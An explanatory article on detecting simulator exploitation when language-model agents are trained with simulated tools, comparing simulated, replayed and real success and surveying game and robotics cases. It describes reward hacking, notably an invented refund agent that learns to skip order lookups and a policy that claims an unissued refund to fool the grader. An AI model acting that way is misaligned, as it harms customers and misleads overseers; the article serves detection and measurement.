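# Detecting Simulator Exploitation by Comparing Simulated and Real-Tool Reward

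## Simulated tools in agent training and how a policy can exploit them

A language-model agent is a language model that can use other software, for example to search a database, book a flight or issue a refund. Developers often train such agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and many use simulated tools for this because the real ones are slow, expensive or risky to call. No simulated tool matches the real one everywhere, and where the two differ, training can reward behaviour that works only in the simulator. Simulator exploitation is behaviour that training has strengthened because errors in the simulator reward it.

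An agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and give its arguments. For example, a call might name `get_user_details` and give a customer's ID. A program then returns an output, usually a few lines of structured text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's loop in *CM2*, a method for training tool-using agents. The model reads the history so far, writes out some reasoning, and then either calls a tool or replies to the user. After a call, the output is added to the history, which the model reads before it acts again. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from the history. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, with all its actions and tool outputs.

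In reinforcement learning, the policy tries the same task several times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, assigns each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and the actions in below-average attempts less likely. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 24 or 48 attempts and weighted each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean, regardless of why the attempt did well.

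### Who answers the call

Sending tool calls to the live tool during training makes the output correct by definition, but the number of calls is enormous. With about 8,000 training dialogues and 48 attempts at each, a single pass through the CM2 data takes more than 350,000 attempts, many with several calls. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules out live services for training because of cost, instability and privacy, and *C-World* (2026) adds rate limits, which providers set to cap how often anyone may call. *AutoForge* (2025) reports that agents training against search engines and other real services spend most of their time waiting.

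The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a less obvious problem with external services. They time out and return inconsistent results, so when an attempt fails, the developers cannot tell whether the policy chose badly or the service malfunctioned.

Calls to real tools can also have unwanted side effects. A payment tool, for example, moves money each time the policy experiments with it. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives unsafe side effects as one reason for trying calls in simulation first. Sometimes no real system is available. A language model wrote the CM2 training dialogues, which involve more than 5,000 tools, and there were no working versions of those tools to run. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) observes that easily accessible live services tend to be simple and read-only. If so, calls that change something,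 such as refunds and bookings, are the most likely to need a simulated substitute.

One substitute for a real tool is a store of recorded responses. It takes few resources to run and is accurate for recorded calls, but a policy in training soon makes calls that nobody has recorded. The recordings also don't reflect what happened earlier in the attempt. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives insufficient balances and expired coupons as examples of failures that stored responses miss, because these failures depend on the state of the account at the time of the call.

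Developers can simulate a service's tools in code by building a small working replica, with a database and functions that read and change its records. τ-bench, a widely used test of airline and retail customer service, uses such replicas. A replica applies the same rules every time and starts each attempt from a known state. Writing replicas by hand takes a lot of work, though, so some projects now have language models write them. A replica can also be wrong. If its author forgot to check that an order exists before refunding it, that check will be missing on every attempt the policy makes.

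The remaining option is to have a language model write the tool's output. Adding a tool then requires little more than a description of it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and Android phones. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a language model supplies everything outside the policy, including the tasks and the judging. Many simulators are hybrids. Zhang and colleagues' simulator returns a stored response when the tool name and arguments exactly match a recorded call, and otherwise has a model write one. Yue and colleagues combine rules, a cache and fine-tuned models to cover a library of 50,011 tool interfaces.

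### Inside a model-written simulator

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) includes both the prompts and a worked example for its system, Simia, which used OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator. For customer-service tasks, the simulator's prompt contains the task description, the company's rules, one or more reference conversations, the current conversation, and the policy's latest message. These are followed by instructions to return an error if the tool call is malformed, to use a matching result from the reference conversations if there is one, and otherwise to generate "reasonable results" from the call's arguments.

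In the worked example, the policy calls `get_user_details` for customer ID nina_cho_7712. In its reasoning, the simulator finds no such call in the reference. It takes what it can from reservation details already in the conversation and makes up plausible values for the other fields. The output looks like a customer database record, with an email address, a street address in New York, a date of birth in March 1990, a credit card, regular membership and one reservation number, but the simulator did not consult a database. If the policy had got the ID wrong, the simulator would have had no customer list to check it against.

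Other simulators receive more information. The *C-World* simulator is given a description of how tools of that category usually respond and fail, the format of the tool's inputs, and a log of the session so far, which helps keep later outputs consistent with earlier ones. For office tasks, Li and colleagues included the task's test data in the simulator's prompt.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as tool simulators on 400 tool calls from environments with working code, so the right answers were known. It describes three typical failures: invented changes to the records, outputs that contradict themselves, and later outputs that omit earlier changes. Each model received the true records and the tool's code, and had to produce both the visible output and the resulting changes to the records. When a call altered three to six items, DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced the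 visible output exactly in 76.5% of cases but got the records right in only 8.5%. A policy would therefore often have seen a correct message while the simulated records behind it were wrong. The 8.5% figure probably overstates the problem, because the test requires an exact match and a model may fail it just by getting wrong a clock reading that it could not know.

Another result from the same test is directly relevant to refunds. On the 20 calls that should fail, all seven models correctly left the records unchanged. But the models had been given the records and the code, and the Simia customer-service prompt does not routinely include either.

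### A refund for an order that does not exist

Suppose a shop trains an agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The example is invented, but each part resembles something in the systems above. A customer asks for a refund but gets one digit of the order number wrong, and no order has that number. The real payment system would reject it. The simulated one is a language model with no table of orders to check, and a confirmation is a plausible output, so it confirms the refund. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the transcript ends with a confirmed refund and 0 otherwise.

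The policy attempts the task eight times. In five attempts, it looks up the order first, finds nothing, and has to ask the customer for more details. This takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes, so only two of the five end in a refund. In the other three, it skips the lookup and sends the wrong number to the refund tool, and all three succeed. The group's mean reward is 0.625, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with that mean. If the real payment system had handled the requests, the three attempts that skipped the lookup would have failed and the mean would have been 0.25.

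| What the policy does | Successes in the simulator | Average reward minus group mean | Successes on the real tool | Average reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order first (5 attempts) | 2 | −0.225 | 2 | +0.15 |
| Refunds at once (3 attempts) | 3 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training with the simulator therefore favours skipping the lookup, whereas training with the real tool would favour doing it. Most customers quote their order number correctly, and skipping the lookup is then harmless with either tool, so nothing discourages the habit. After enough tasks, the policy may stop looking orders up altogether. Once deployed, it will send mistyped numbers to a payment system that rejects them or, worse, matches them to somebody else's order.

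The policy can learn this exploit without intending to, or even recognizing that the tool is simulated. Before training, it sometimes left out the lookup by chance. Those attempts earned reward, so training made them more common. A policy might also reason explicitly about the simulator's weaknesses. That would count as exploitation too, and the arithmetic in the table would be the same.

Training the policy can also make the simulator less reliable. In its survey of text-based simulators, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "hallucination drift", in which the simulated responses become less like anything a real environment would return as the policy explores situations that were not in the simulator's training data. A policy that has learned to send unchecked order numbers will produce more of these situations than the initial policy did.

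### Errors, exploitation and the grader

A simulator error is any difference between what the simulator returns and what the real tool would return. Many errors have no effect on the policy, such as a made-up date of birth in a task that doesn't use it. Others hurt the policy, as when the simulator reports that a real order is missing and a sound attempt fails. Some may even help it learn. In one of Li and colleagues' office tasks, the real environment returned only a terse, fixed failure message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the proposed time overlapped with a lunch break, which the policy used to correct itself. That explanation is still an error, but rescheduling around lunch is a good thing to learn. An error counts as exploitation only if it rewards a behaviour and training strengthens that behaviour because of that reward.

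A policy can also exploit the grader, which is a separate problem from exploiting the simulator. For example, the policy might never call the refund tool and simply write that the refund has gone through, and the grader might accept this. Every tool output in that transcript could be accurate, and the mistake would be in the scoring. In their office tasks, Li and colleagues guard against this by instructing the grader not to take the policy's own claim to have finished as proof. The two problems need different fixes. A stricter grader would catch the unsupported claim, but if it saw only the transcript, it would still miss a refund that the simulator had wrongly confirmed. A better payment simulator would prevent the false confirmation but wouldn't stop the grader from accepting the unsupported claim.

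In real systems, the two roles can be closely linked. Simia gives both to o4-mini, with a separate prompt for each. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai et al., 2026), a method for planning long sequences of tool calls, bases part of the reward on the simulator's output. A step gains 0.5 when the simulator returns a valid execution and loses 0.5 when it returns an error, so a false confirmation yields 1 point more than a correct rejection. PhGPO also adds 0.5 for choosing the tool that a reference solution uses next, so a policy that skipped a lookup in the reference would miss some reward. How much a policy gains from a simulator error therefore depends on the whole reward scheme.

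The simulator may also play the user. In Simia's customer-service training, the model that writes the tool outputs also writes the customer's replies. Zhang and colleagues instead take the user's messages from existing dialogues. This avoids invented replies, but the user cannot react to what the policy does. An invented customer can make errors that raise the policy's reward, for example by supplying a missing detail unasked or by thanking the agent for a refund that never arrived. The survey by Li and colleagues cites an experiment by Naous and colleagues, who trained a model of user behaviour on 384,000 real conversations. Agents succeeded far less often with it than with a general-purpose model told to play the user. This suggests that an obliging user can make a task much easier, though the experiment did not show that any policy had learned to exploit one.

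A policy's success rate in the simulator can rise because the policy has become more skilled or because it has learned to exploit simulator errors. Developers therefore need to compare simulated results with results from the real tools. They can either run the policy's simulated actions unchanged on the real tools or let the policy attempt the tasks again and react to real outputs. Either comparison should estimate how much of the simulated success would remain with the real tools, and whether training increased the part that is lost because the simulator was wrong.

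## What a gap between simulated and real success measures

A developer can measure a policy's success in three ways on the same set of tasks. Simulated success is the share of attempts that succeed when the simulator answers the tool calls. Replayed success is the share that succeed when the developer runs the actions the policy chose in the simulator, unchanged, on the real tools. Fresh real success is the share that succeed when the policy attempts the tasks from the start with the real tools and can react to what they return. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported all three rates for seven language models acting in text games and on a mock shopping site.

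The replay gap is simulated success minus replayed success. The fresh-run gap is simulated success minus fresh real success. A simple identity links them:

fresh-run gap = replay gap + (replayed success − fresh real success)

Replayed success enters the right-hand side once with a minus sign, inside the replay gap, and once with a plus sign, so it cancels.

### Why the two gaps differ

The term in brackets is usually negative because a replay continues with the remaining actions even after a real tool returns an error, whereas in a fresh run the policy reads the error and can try something else.

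*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent tried to put down a tissue box with `put`, a command the game does not support. In a simulation run by a prompted language model, the command worked anyway, and the agent went on to finish the task in a state the real game had never reached. When a more careful simulator correctly left the box in the agent's hands, the agent noticed, found that the valid command was `move`, and recovered. Over the whole test, the prompted simulator gave 97% simulated success, 3% replayed success and 93% fresh real success. The replay gap was 94 points, the fresh-run gap was 4, and the bracketed term was −90.

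The term can also be positive. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on a game about school science experiments, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 37% of runs in the real game, but 44% of its attempts in a simulator succeeded when their actions were replayed in the real game. Chance may account for some of that difference. A simulator can also steer a policy towards better actions than the real tool would, for instance by returning a more informative error message.

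A replay can fail even when the simulator behaves exactly like the real tool. Suppose a booking tool returns a random reference number, and the policy then uses that number to add a suitcase. A perfect simulator would also return a random number, but on replay the real tool issues a different one, so the recorded suitcase request fails. Improving the simulator can't remove this part of the replay gap. A fresh run avoids the problem because the policy reads the new number.

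### How far simulator errors can move the success rate

Even a simulator that is nearly always right can produce a large fresh-run gap if the policy makes many calls. Calculating how large the gap can be requires a measure of how much the simulated and real outputs differ, usually total variation distance.

The total variation distance measures how much the simulator and the real tool differ on one call after one history. Each possible output has one probability under the simulator and another under the real tool. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap. If the real payment system always rejects a certain refund and the simulator rejects it 99 times in 100, the distance is 0.01. If the simulator always confirms it, the distance is 1. An output must include any change to the tool's records, because later calls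 and the grader may depend on them.

Now suppose that the distance is at most e at each of H calls, on every history the policy visits. Imagine the policy attempting a task in the simulator and with the real tools side by side, using the same random choices in both. Both runs start from the same task, so the policy makes the same first call. One can pair the random draws of the simulator and the real tool so that their outputs match as often as the overlap allows, which is with probability at least 1 − e. If they match, the two histories are still identical, the policy makes the same second call, and the outputs again match with probability at least 1 − e. After H calls, the histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Identical histories and records earn the same grade, so only the runs that have split can make the success rates differ:

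difference in success rates ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

The argument relies on a general result that the distance between the two distributions of trajectories limits how much a policy's value can differ between them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents this result as part of the "simulation lemma". For the step-by-step part of the argument, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap left by the previous step.

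| Largest error per call (e) | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 26 points | 63 points |
| 5% | 40 points | 79 points | 99 points |

With e = 0.01 and H = 30, simulated and fresh real success can differ by as much as 26 points. For example, suppose the real service drops one call in a hundred, any dropped call ruins the attempt, and the simulator never drops calls. A policy that otherwise always succeeds would score 100% in the simulator and 0.99^30, or 74%, with the real tools. Lobel and Parr use a similar example to show that tightening their bound requires knowing more about the simulator's errors.

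The 1% must be an upper limit for every history the policy visits. If it is only an average over the policy's calls, each error could fall in a different attempt, and the limit on the gap rises to e × H, or 30 points. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this kind of average, taken over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator.

Other bounds use the largest error anywhere, including on histories that the policy never reaches. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), which presents a simulator called DreamGym, includes one in a proof that training in simulation can improve real performance. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's and is at most 1 before discounting, no policy can score more than 100. With a 1% error in the simulator's responses, this bound allows the simulated and real scores to differ by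 up to 198, so it guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr's bound gives just under 50 for the same case.

If a language model wrote the simulator, its largest error is probably close to 1, because there will be some call that the real tool always rejects and the simulator nearly always accepts. A useful bound therefore has to use the error on the histories that a particular policy visits.

Even then, the bound can greatly overstate the gap, because total variation counts every difference in output, even those that don't affect success. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* gives the example of a simulated weather service that reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle on a day when the real weather is different. The policy can still learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. If the simulated weather never matches the real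 weather, e is 1 and the bound is 100 points, although the policy may do equally well with either service. The bound can therefore rule out a large fresh-run gap when e is small, but it can't show that one exists when e is large.

### How training can raise the error

The value of e depends on the policy as well as the simulator, because different policies visit different histories. Suppose the simulated refund tool's only error is that it always accepts order numbers that do not exist. The refund agent sends such a number in 1 call out of 1,000 at the start of training, and in 1 out of 50 once it has learned to skip the lookup. The average error per call rises from 0.1% to 2%, so for attempts of ten calls, the limit on the fresh-run gap rises from 1 point to 20, even though the simulator has not changed.

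Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about simulators in general in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single step that a policy learns to revisit. Their bounds include a "coverage constant", the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a situation more often than it occurs in the data used to build the simulator. In the refund example, if the data resemble the starting policy's calls, the constant is at least 20. If the data contain no calls with nonexistent numbers, the constant is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing.

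The policy also drifts towards errors that make its actions look better than they are. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) explains why, using controllers, such as one for a helicopter, that engineers design with a model fitted to recorded data. Where the recordings are sparse, the model may be badly wrong, and in some of those places it will make an action look much better than it is. A method that searches for the best actions is drawn to those places. Errors that make good actions look worse drive it away, so they affect few of its later attempts.

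Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting real data with the latest policy and refitting the model. For the same reason, a developer who measures a tool simulator's accuracy on calls from the starting checkpoint has to repeat the test on calls from a later checkpoint, because the first test gives little information about the errors that the later checkpoint encounters.

Dann and colleagues suggest looking for such errors deliberately. They define a second learning problem, in which a policy acts in the real environment and earns reward wherever the simulator's prediction is wrong. They prove that, if small changes in the situation have only limited effects on a policy's expected score, the gap for any policy is at most a constant times the maximum reward in this second problem. A developer could therefore train one policy to find a simulator's weak points before training another to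 do the task. However, training the first policy requires real tool calls, which the simulator was meant to replace.

### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Choosing between policies by their simulated scores also favours the ones the simulator overestimates. Suppose three checkpoints would each succeed on 50% of tasks with the real tools, and simulator errors add 0, 5 and 20 points to their simulated scores. A developer who deploys the top-scoring checkpoint gets the one whose score is 20 points too high.

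*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With 30 options, it is about two standard deviations too high.

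The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of many checkpoints. A checkpoint with a success rate of 50%, tested on 200 tasks, has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 30 such checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 7 points better than it was. The bias is smaller for checkpoints from one training run, because they tend to succeed on the same tasks. But *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) confirms that the winner's score is still biased upward when all the models share one test set. Testing the winner again on new simulated tasks removes the part of the overestimate due to luck, but not the part due to simulator errors, since the same simulator will make the same kinds of error on the new tasks.

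Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to robots. They trained each robot's control policy on several simulators at once, drawing physical properties such as mass and friction at random for each. A policy's sampled score is its average over the simulators drawn, and its true score is its average over the whole range of possible simulators. They define the "simulation optimization bias" as the sampled score of the policy that does best on the sample, averaged over repeated samples, minus the true score of the policy with the highest true score.

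This bias is never negative. The policy with the best true score has a sampled score that equals its true score when averaged over many samples. In each sample, the winner scores at least as high as this policy, so the winner's average sampled score is at least the best true score. The winner's own true score can't be higher than the best one, so its sampled score exceeds its true score, on average, by at least the bias.

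Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus and does not know which. The person sets the spring, aiming to fly as low as possible, but gravity and the spring's behaviour differ between the planets. Each planet has a setting that gives a height of exactly zero, so tuning on a single simulated planet can produce a perfect simulated result. On the other planet, the same setting throws the person into the air. The bias shrank as the number of random draws of the planet increased, but it was still about 0.9 metres with 30 draws.

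The proof assumes that the real system comes from the same range as the simulators, so that the simulators' errors cancel on average. This assumption may not hold when a single language model stands in for a payment system. If the model tends to confirm requests that the real system would reject, the overestimate will be larger than selection alone would produce. A tendency to reject valid requests may instead offset the effect of selection, or even make simulated success lower than real success.

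Developers can estimate this bias without any real runs, which *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) notes as an advantage over a measure that needs them. But without real runs, the estimate cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share. If a developer tested a refund agent on five language-model simulators and all five confirmed refunds for missing orders, the agent's scores would agree closely and all be too high.

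### The refund agent before and after training

The shop that trains an agent to issue refunds can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. The developer saves one checkpoint at the start of training and another at step 500, runs both on the same test tasks in the simulator, and then replays their actions on the real tools. For simplicity, the example assumes that every attempt that fails in the simulator also fails on replay. The replay gap then equals the share of attempts that are false successes, meaning that they succeed in the simulator but fail on replay.

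| Checkpoint | Simulated success | Replayed success | Replay gap | Simulated successes that fail on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 44% | 6 points | 12% |
| Step 500 | 80% | 48% | 32 points | 40% |
| Change | +30 points | +4 points | +26 points | +28 points |

Training raised the success rate by 30 points in the simulator but by only 4 in replay with real tools. The other 26 points come from attempts that work only in the simulator. In general, the real gain equals the simulated gain minus the growth in the gap, here 30 − 26 = 4. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* begins its proof with the same subtraction, using fresh real runs instead of replays.

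Fresh runs might show a smaller gap in this case. At step 500, the agent sends unchecked order numbers to the payment system. If it looks up the order after a rejection, its real success in fresh runs might be 60%, making the gap 20 points instead of 32. If it has lost the ability to handle a missing order during training, real success might stay at 48%. The agent also can't recover from some mistakes, such as paying a refund on another customer's order.

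Growth in the gap is better evidence of exploitation than its level at one checkpoint. The starting policy has not yet been trained in this simulator, so its gap of 6 points must have other causes. The simulator may have an outdated product list, or the real service may sometimes time out. The ALFWorld agent had a replay gap of 94 points even though it was never trained in that simulator. A large gap that stays the same throughout training is also compatible with genuine learning, because any gain in the simulator is then matched by an equal gain on the real tools.

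A small gap can also be misleading. Suppose a different simulator wrongly rejects many valid refunds, so that the starting checkpoint scores 30% simulated and 44% replayed, a gap of −14 points. At step 500 the scores are 50% and 48%. The gap has grown by 16 points, because simulated success rose by 20 points and real success by only 4. But a developer who checked only step 500 would see a gap of 2 points and think the simulator was accurate.

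A growing gap doesn't prove exploitation either. The gap can grow simply because the policy succeeds more often in simulation. If 12% of the refund agent's simulated successes had failed on replay at both checkpoints, its gap would still have grown from 6 points to 9.6, which accounts for 3.6 points of the 26-point increase. The policy may also have learned to persist with harder tasks that need more calls. With an error of at most 1% per call, going from 10 calls to 30 raises the upper limit on the fresh-run gap from 10 points to 26, even if no error earned the policy reward. And a policy that has learned to use reference numbers properly will fail more replays, for the reason given earlier, even though it has become more capable.

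A policy may be exploiting the simulator even though the gap between its simulated and real success stays flat, if it also learns to avoid other calls that fail only on the real tools. To establish exploitation, a developer has to test the cause, for example by correcting the suspected simulator error and retraining the policy.

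## Simulated and real reward compared in games and robotics

The best-controlled comparisons of simulated and real scores come from video games and robotics. Researchers in both fields train policies inside learned simulators, or world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what follows each action. The researchers can then test the trained policy in the real game, on a robot, or in a trusted physics program.

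### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small policy to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained the policy entirely on the second network's predictions and tested it in the real game.

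In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some attempts. Even when a fireball began to form, the policy could move in a way that made the fireball vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the policy reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the simulator's predictions were poor. They add that the policy received the simulator's internal state as an input, which made the simulator's weak points easier to find. An agent that calls simulated tools normally sees only their outputs, so it has less information for finding their weak points.

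The amount of randomness in the simulator made a large difference. For each frame, the network predicts several possible outcomes with their probabilities and draws one. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and averaged each policy's score over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game | Difference |
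|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 | |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but did no better than random play in the real game. Choosing among the five policies by simulated score would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

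At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost never samples the outcome in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear and any policy would have survived. Most of that gap is therefore simulator error and not exploitation, because the error didn't reward one behaviour over another. A simulated score for random play would have confirmed this. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they depended on how the policy moved.

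A noisier simulator is harder to exploit because such a trick works only if the simulator responds to certain moves in a particular way. With more randomness, the same moves lead to different results, so the trick often fails and earns less on average, while dodging still works. But noise also makes the simulated game harder than the real one, since fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, the policy's real score fell back to 753. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing policies in the real game.

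Noise can also restore only those events that the simulator has learned to predict. Random players survived for about 210 steps, so the Doom recordings gave the simulator many fireballs and deaths to learn from. Language models also have a temperature setting, which researchers have varied in an experiment with simulated users. But if a simulated payment tool assigns almost no probability to a rejection, a higher temperature may do little more than reword the confirmation.

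### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found an exploit that failed on a physical robot. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a copy in a simulator called Habitat, and ran nine navigation models in both places. Some models had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, which let them cut corners through space that a robot cannot cross, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall.

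Across the nine models, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Kadian and colleagues then changed a few of the simulator's settings, which raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose the settings to maximise this kind of correlation, so the figure would probably be somewhat lower for new models. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can make a simulator's scores much more informative without making the simulator accurate in every respect.

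### A walking robot whose simulator had never seen a fall

The ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The Robotic World Model, a published simulator of this robot, predicts 45 measurements of its body 50 times a second. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt this simulator, trained the rebuilt versions on the 200 seconds of walking data that its original authors had released, and trained walking policies inside them. Singh used a hand-built model of the ANYmal in MuJoCo, a conventional physics program, in place of a real robot. The original authors' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in MuJoCo.

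Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes, yet they had the highest simulated rewards, at 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the released simulator had a simulated reward of 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. In the rebuilt simulators, each a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, or about one, ended in a fall.

Singh's diagnosis has two parts. First, the 10,000 recorded time steps contain no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true history of a robot about to fall, these simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Second, the policies reached situations and sent commands outside the training data. These were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the authors' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained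 in the released simulator.

The simulators' accuracy on held-out recordings did not reveal the problem, because those recordings contained only the same fault-free walking, which the simulators predicted well.

In a later experiment, Singh took the released simulator, which produces walking policies, and made 18 copies with varying amounts of extra training on data from the physics program. All 18 predicted that program's motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them, including the three with the lowest eight-step error, produced policies that failed to walk.

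How well the original authors' policy followed its commands inside each simulator was a far better guide than eight-step error to which simulators produced better policies. Singh cautions that this test may measure only how far each simulator had moved from the released one, since all of them started as copies of it. A software developer could try a similar test by running an agent with a known real success rate in a tool simulator before training a new agent there.

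Singh describes the falling policies as model exploitation, and the high simulated rewards support this. The role of the missing falls is less certain. Singh also trained new simulators on 6 million time steps from the physics program, some of them recorded from earlier policies that often fell. These simulators erred in the opposite direction. In the most accurate one, the authors' policy fell in 39% of simulated episodes, although it almost never fell in the physics program. In another, a new policy learned to end each episode after a single step, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed anything it could earn by walking. Singh traced part of the trouble to mistakes in scaling and training the new simulators, so the experiment can't show whether adding falls would have been enough.

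In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) updated the simulator partway through training because a policy can move beyond the data the simulator was built from. They built a video simulator of a robot arm from 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, trained the policy in it, and then refitted the simulator with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. Average success on four sets of benchmark tasks rose from 40.5% with the weak starting policy to 69.5%. A rival method used the same number of attempts to build one fixed simulator and reached 50.9%, with no gain on the longest tasks. The *WoVR* simulator was also better in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refitting.

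### Matched attempts with robot arms

Several studies from 2026 compare individual simulated attempts with real ones. *WALL-SS* (2026), by the company X Square Robot, presents a simulator that generates video from a robot's cameras. The policy sees the generated video and chooses its next action, just as it would with real cameras. The team ran five checkpoints of a policy on six tasks, such as pouring water and putting a ring on a rod, from 20 starting positions each. That gave 600 pairs of simulated and real attempts, which people labelled as successes or failures without knowing which were real. The published totals imply these counts:

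| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 240 | 45 | 285 |
| Simulated failure | 28 | 287 | 315 |
| Total | 268 | 332 | 600 |

The false-positive rate, which is the share of real failures that were successes in the simulator, is 45 out of 332, or 13.6%. A developer who sees only the simulator might care more about the share of simulated successes that were failures on the robot, which is 45 out of 285, or 16%.

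These 45 cases differ slightly from the false successes in replays, because the policy could react to what it saw in both runs and may have acted differently. A grip that slips once may also hold the next time by chance, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes give a different result from the real robot. Running each starting position twice on the real robot would show how often the result changes by chance.

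*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the actions fixed, recording action sequences on real robots and feeding them unchanged into learned simulators. About 40% of the human-operated recordings were failed attempts. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the simulator shows it being picked up. The simulator that tracked the arm best over full episodes scored 73 out of 100 for the positions of the arm and objects but 60 for the physical outcome. A tool developer needs to replay actions in the other direction, from the simulator to the real tool, because actions recorded on the real robot won't include tricks that a policy has learned in the simulator.

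Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, compared simulated and real success rates on three tasks. The simulated rate was lower than the real one on all three: 68.3% versus 83.3% for sorting cubes, 92.5% versus 96.7% for stacking bowls, and 33.3% versus 50.0% for stacking blocks. The average gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 63 for an earlier simulator, Ctrl-World. Across several checkpoints and the three tasks, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.94.

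### What each measure reveals

The average error is the average gap between simulated and real success rates, regardless of which is higher. The X Square Robot team found an average error of 6.2 points across the 30 combinations of task and checkpoint. This shows how far off a reported success rate is likely to be, but opposite mistakes cancel within each rate. Over all 600 pairs, 45 simulated successes failed in reality and 28 simulated failures succeeded, so the total number of successes differs by 17 attempts, or 2.8 points.

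Ma and colleagues' cube-sorting result shows that success rates reveal little about individual attempts. The rates correspond to roughly 50 real and 41 simulated successes out of 60. They would be the same whether the simulator showed a success in none of the ten real failures or in all ten.

Rank correlation is 1 if the simulator puts the policies in the same order as reality and −1 if it reverses the order. For the five Doom policies it is −0.7, although each was scored in a different version of the simulator. The X Square Robot team's average was 0.88, and the checkpoint with the best simulated score fell short of the best real success rate by 2.5 points on average. Rank correlation is the measure to use for choosing between checkpoints, but it ignores the size of the scores. Ctrl-World's success rates for cubes, bowls and blocks (11.5%, 24.1% and 4.9%) were far too low, but they put the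 three tasks in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. Rank correlation between checkpoints can also stay at 1 while exploitation grows, if training raises real success a little and simulated success a lot.

Ma and colleagues' 0.94 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It combines easy and hard tasks, so a simulator could get a high correlation simply by making tasks with bowls easier than tasks with blocks. The X Square Robot team avoided this by ranking checkpoints within each task.

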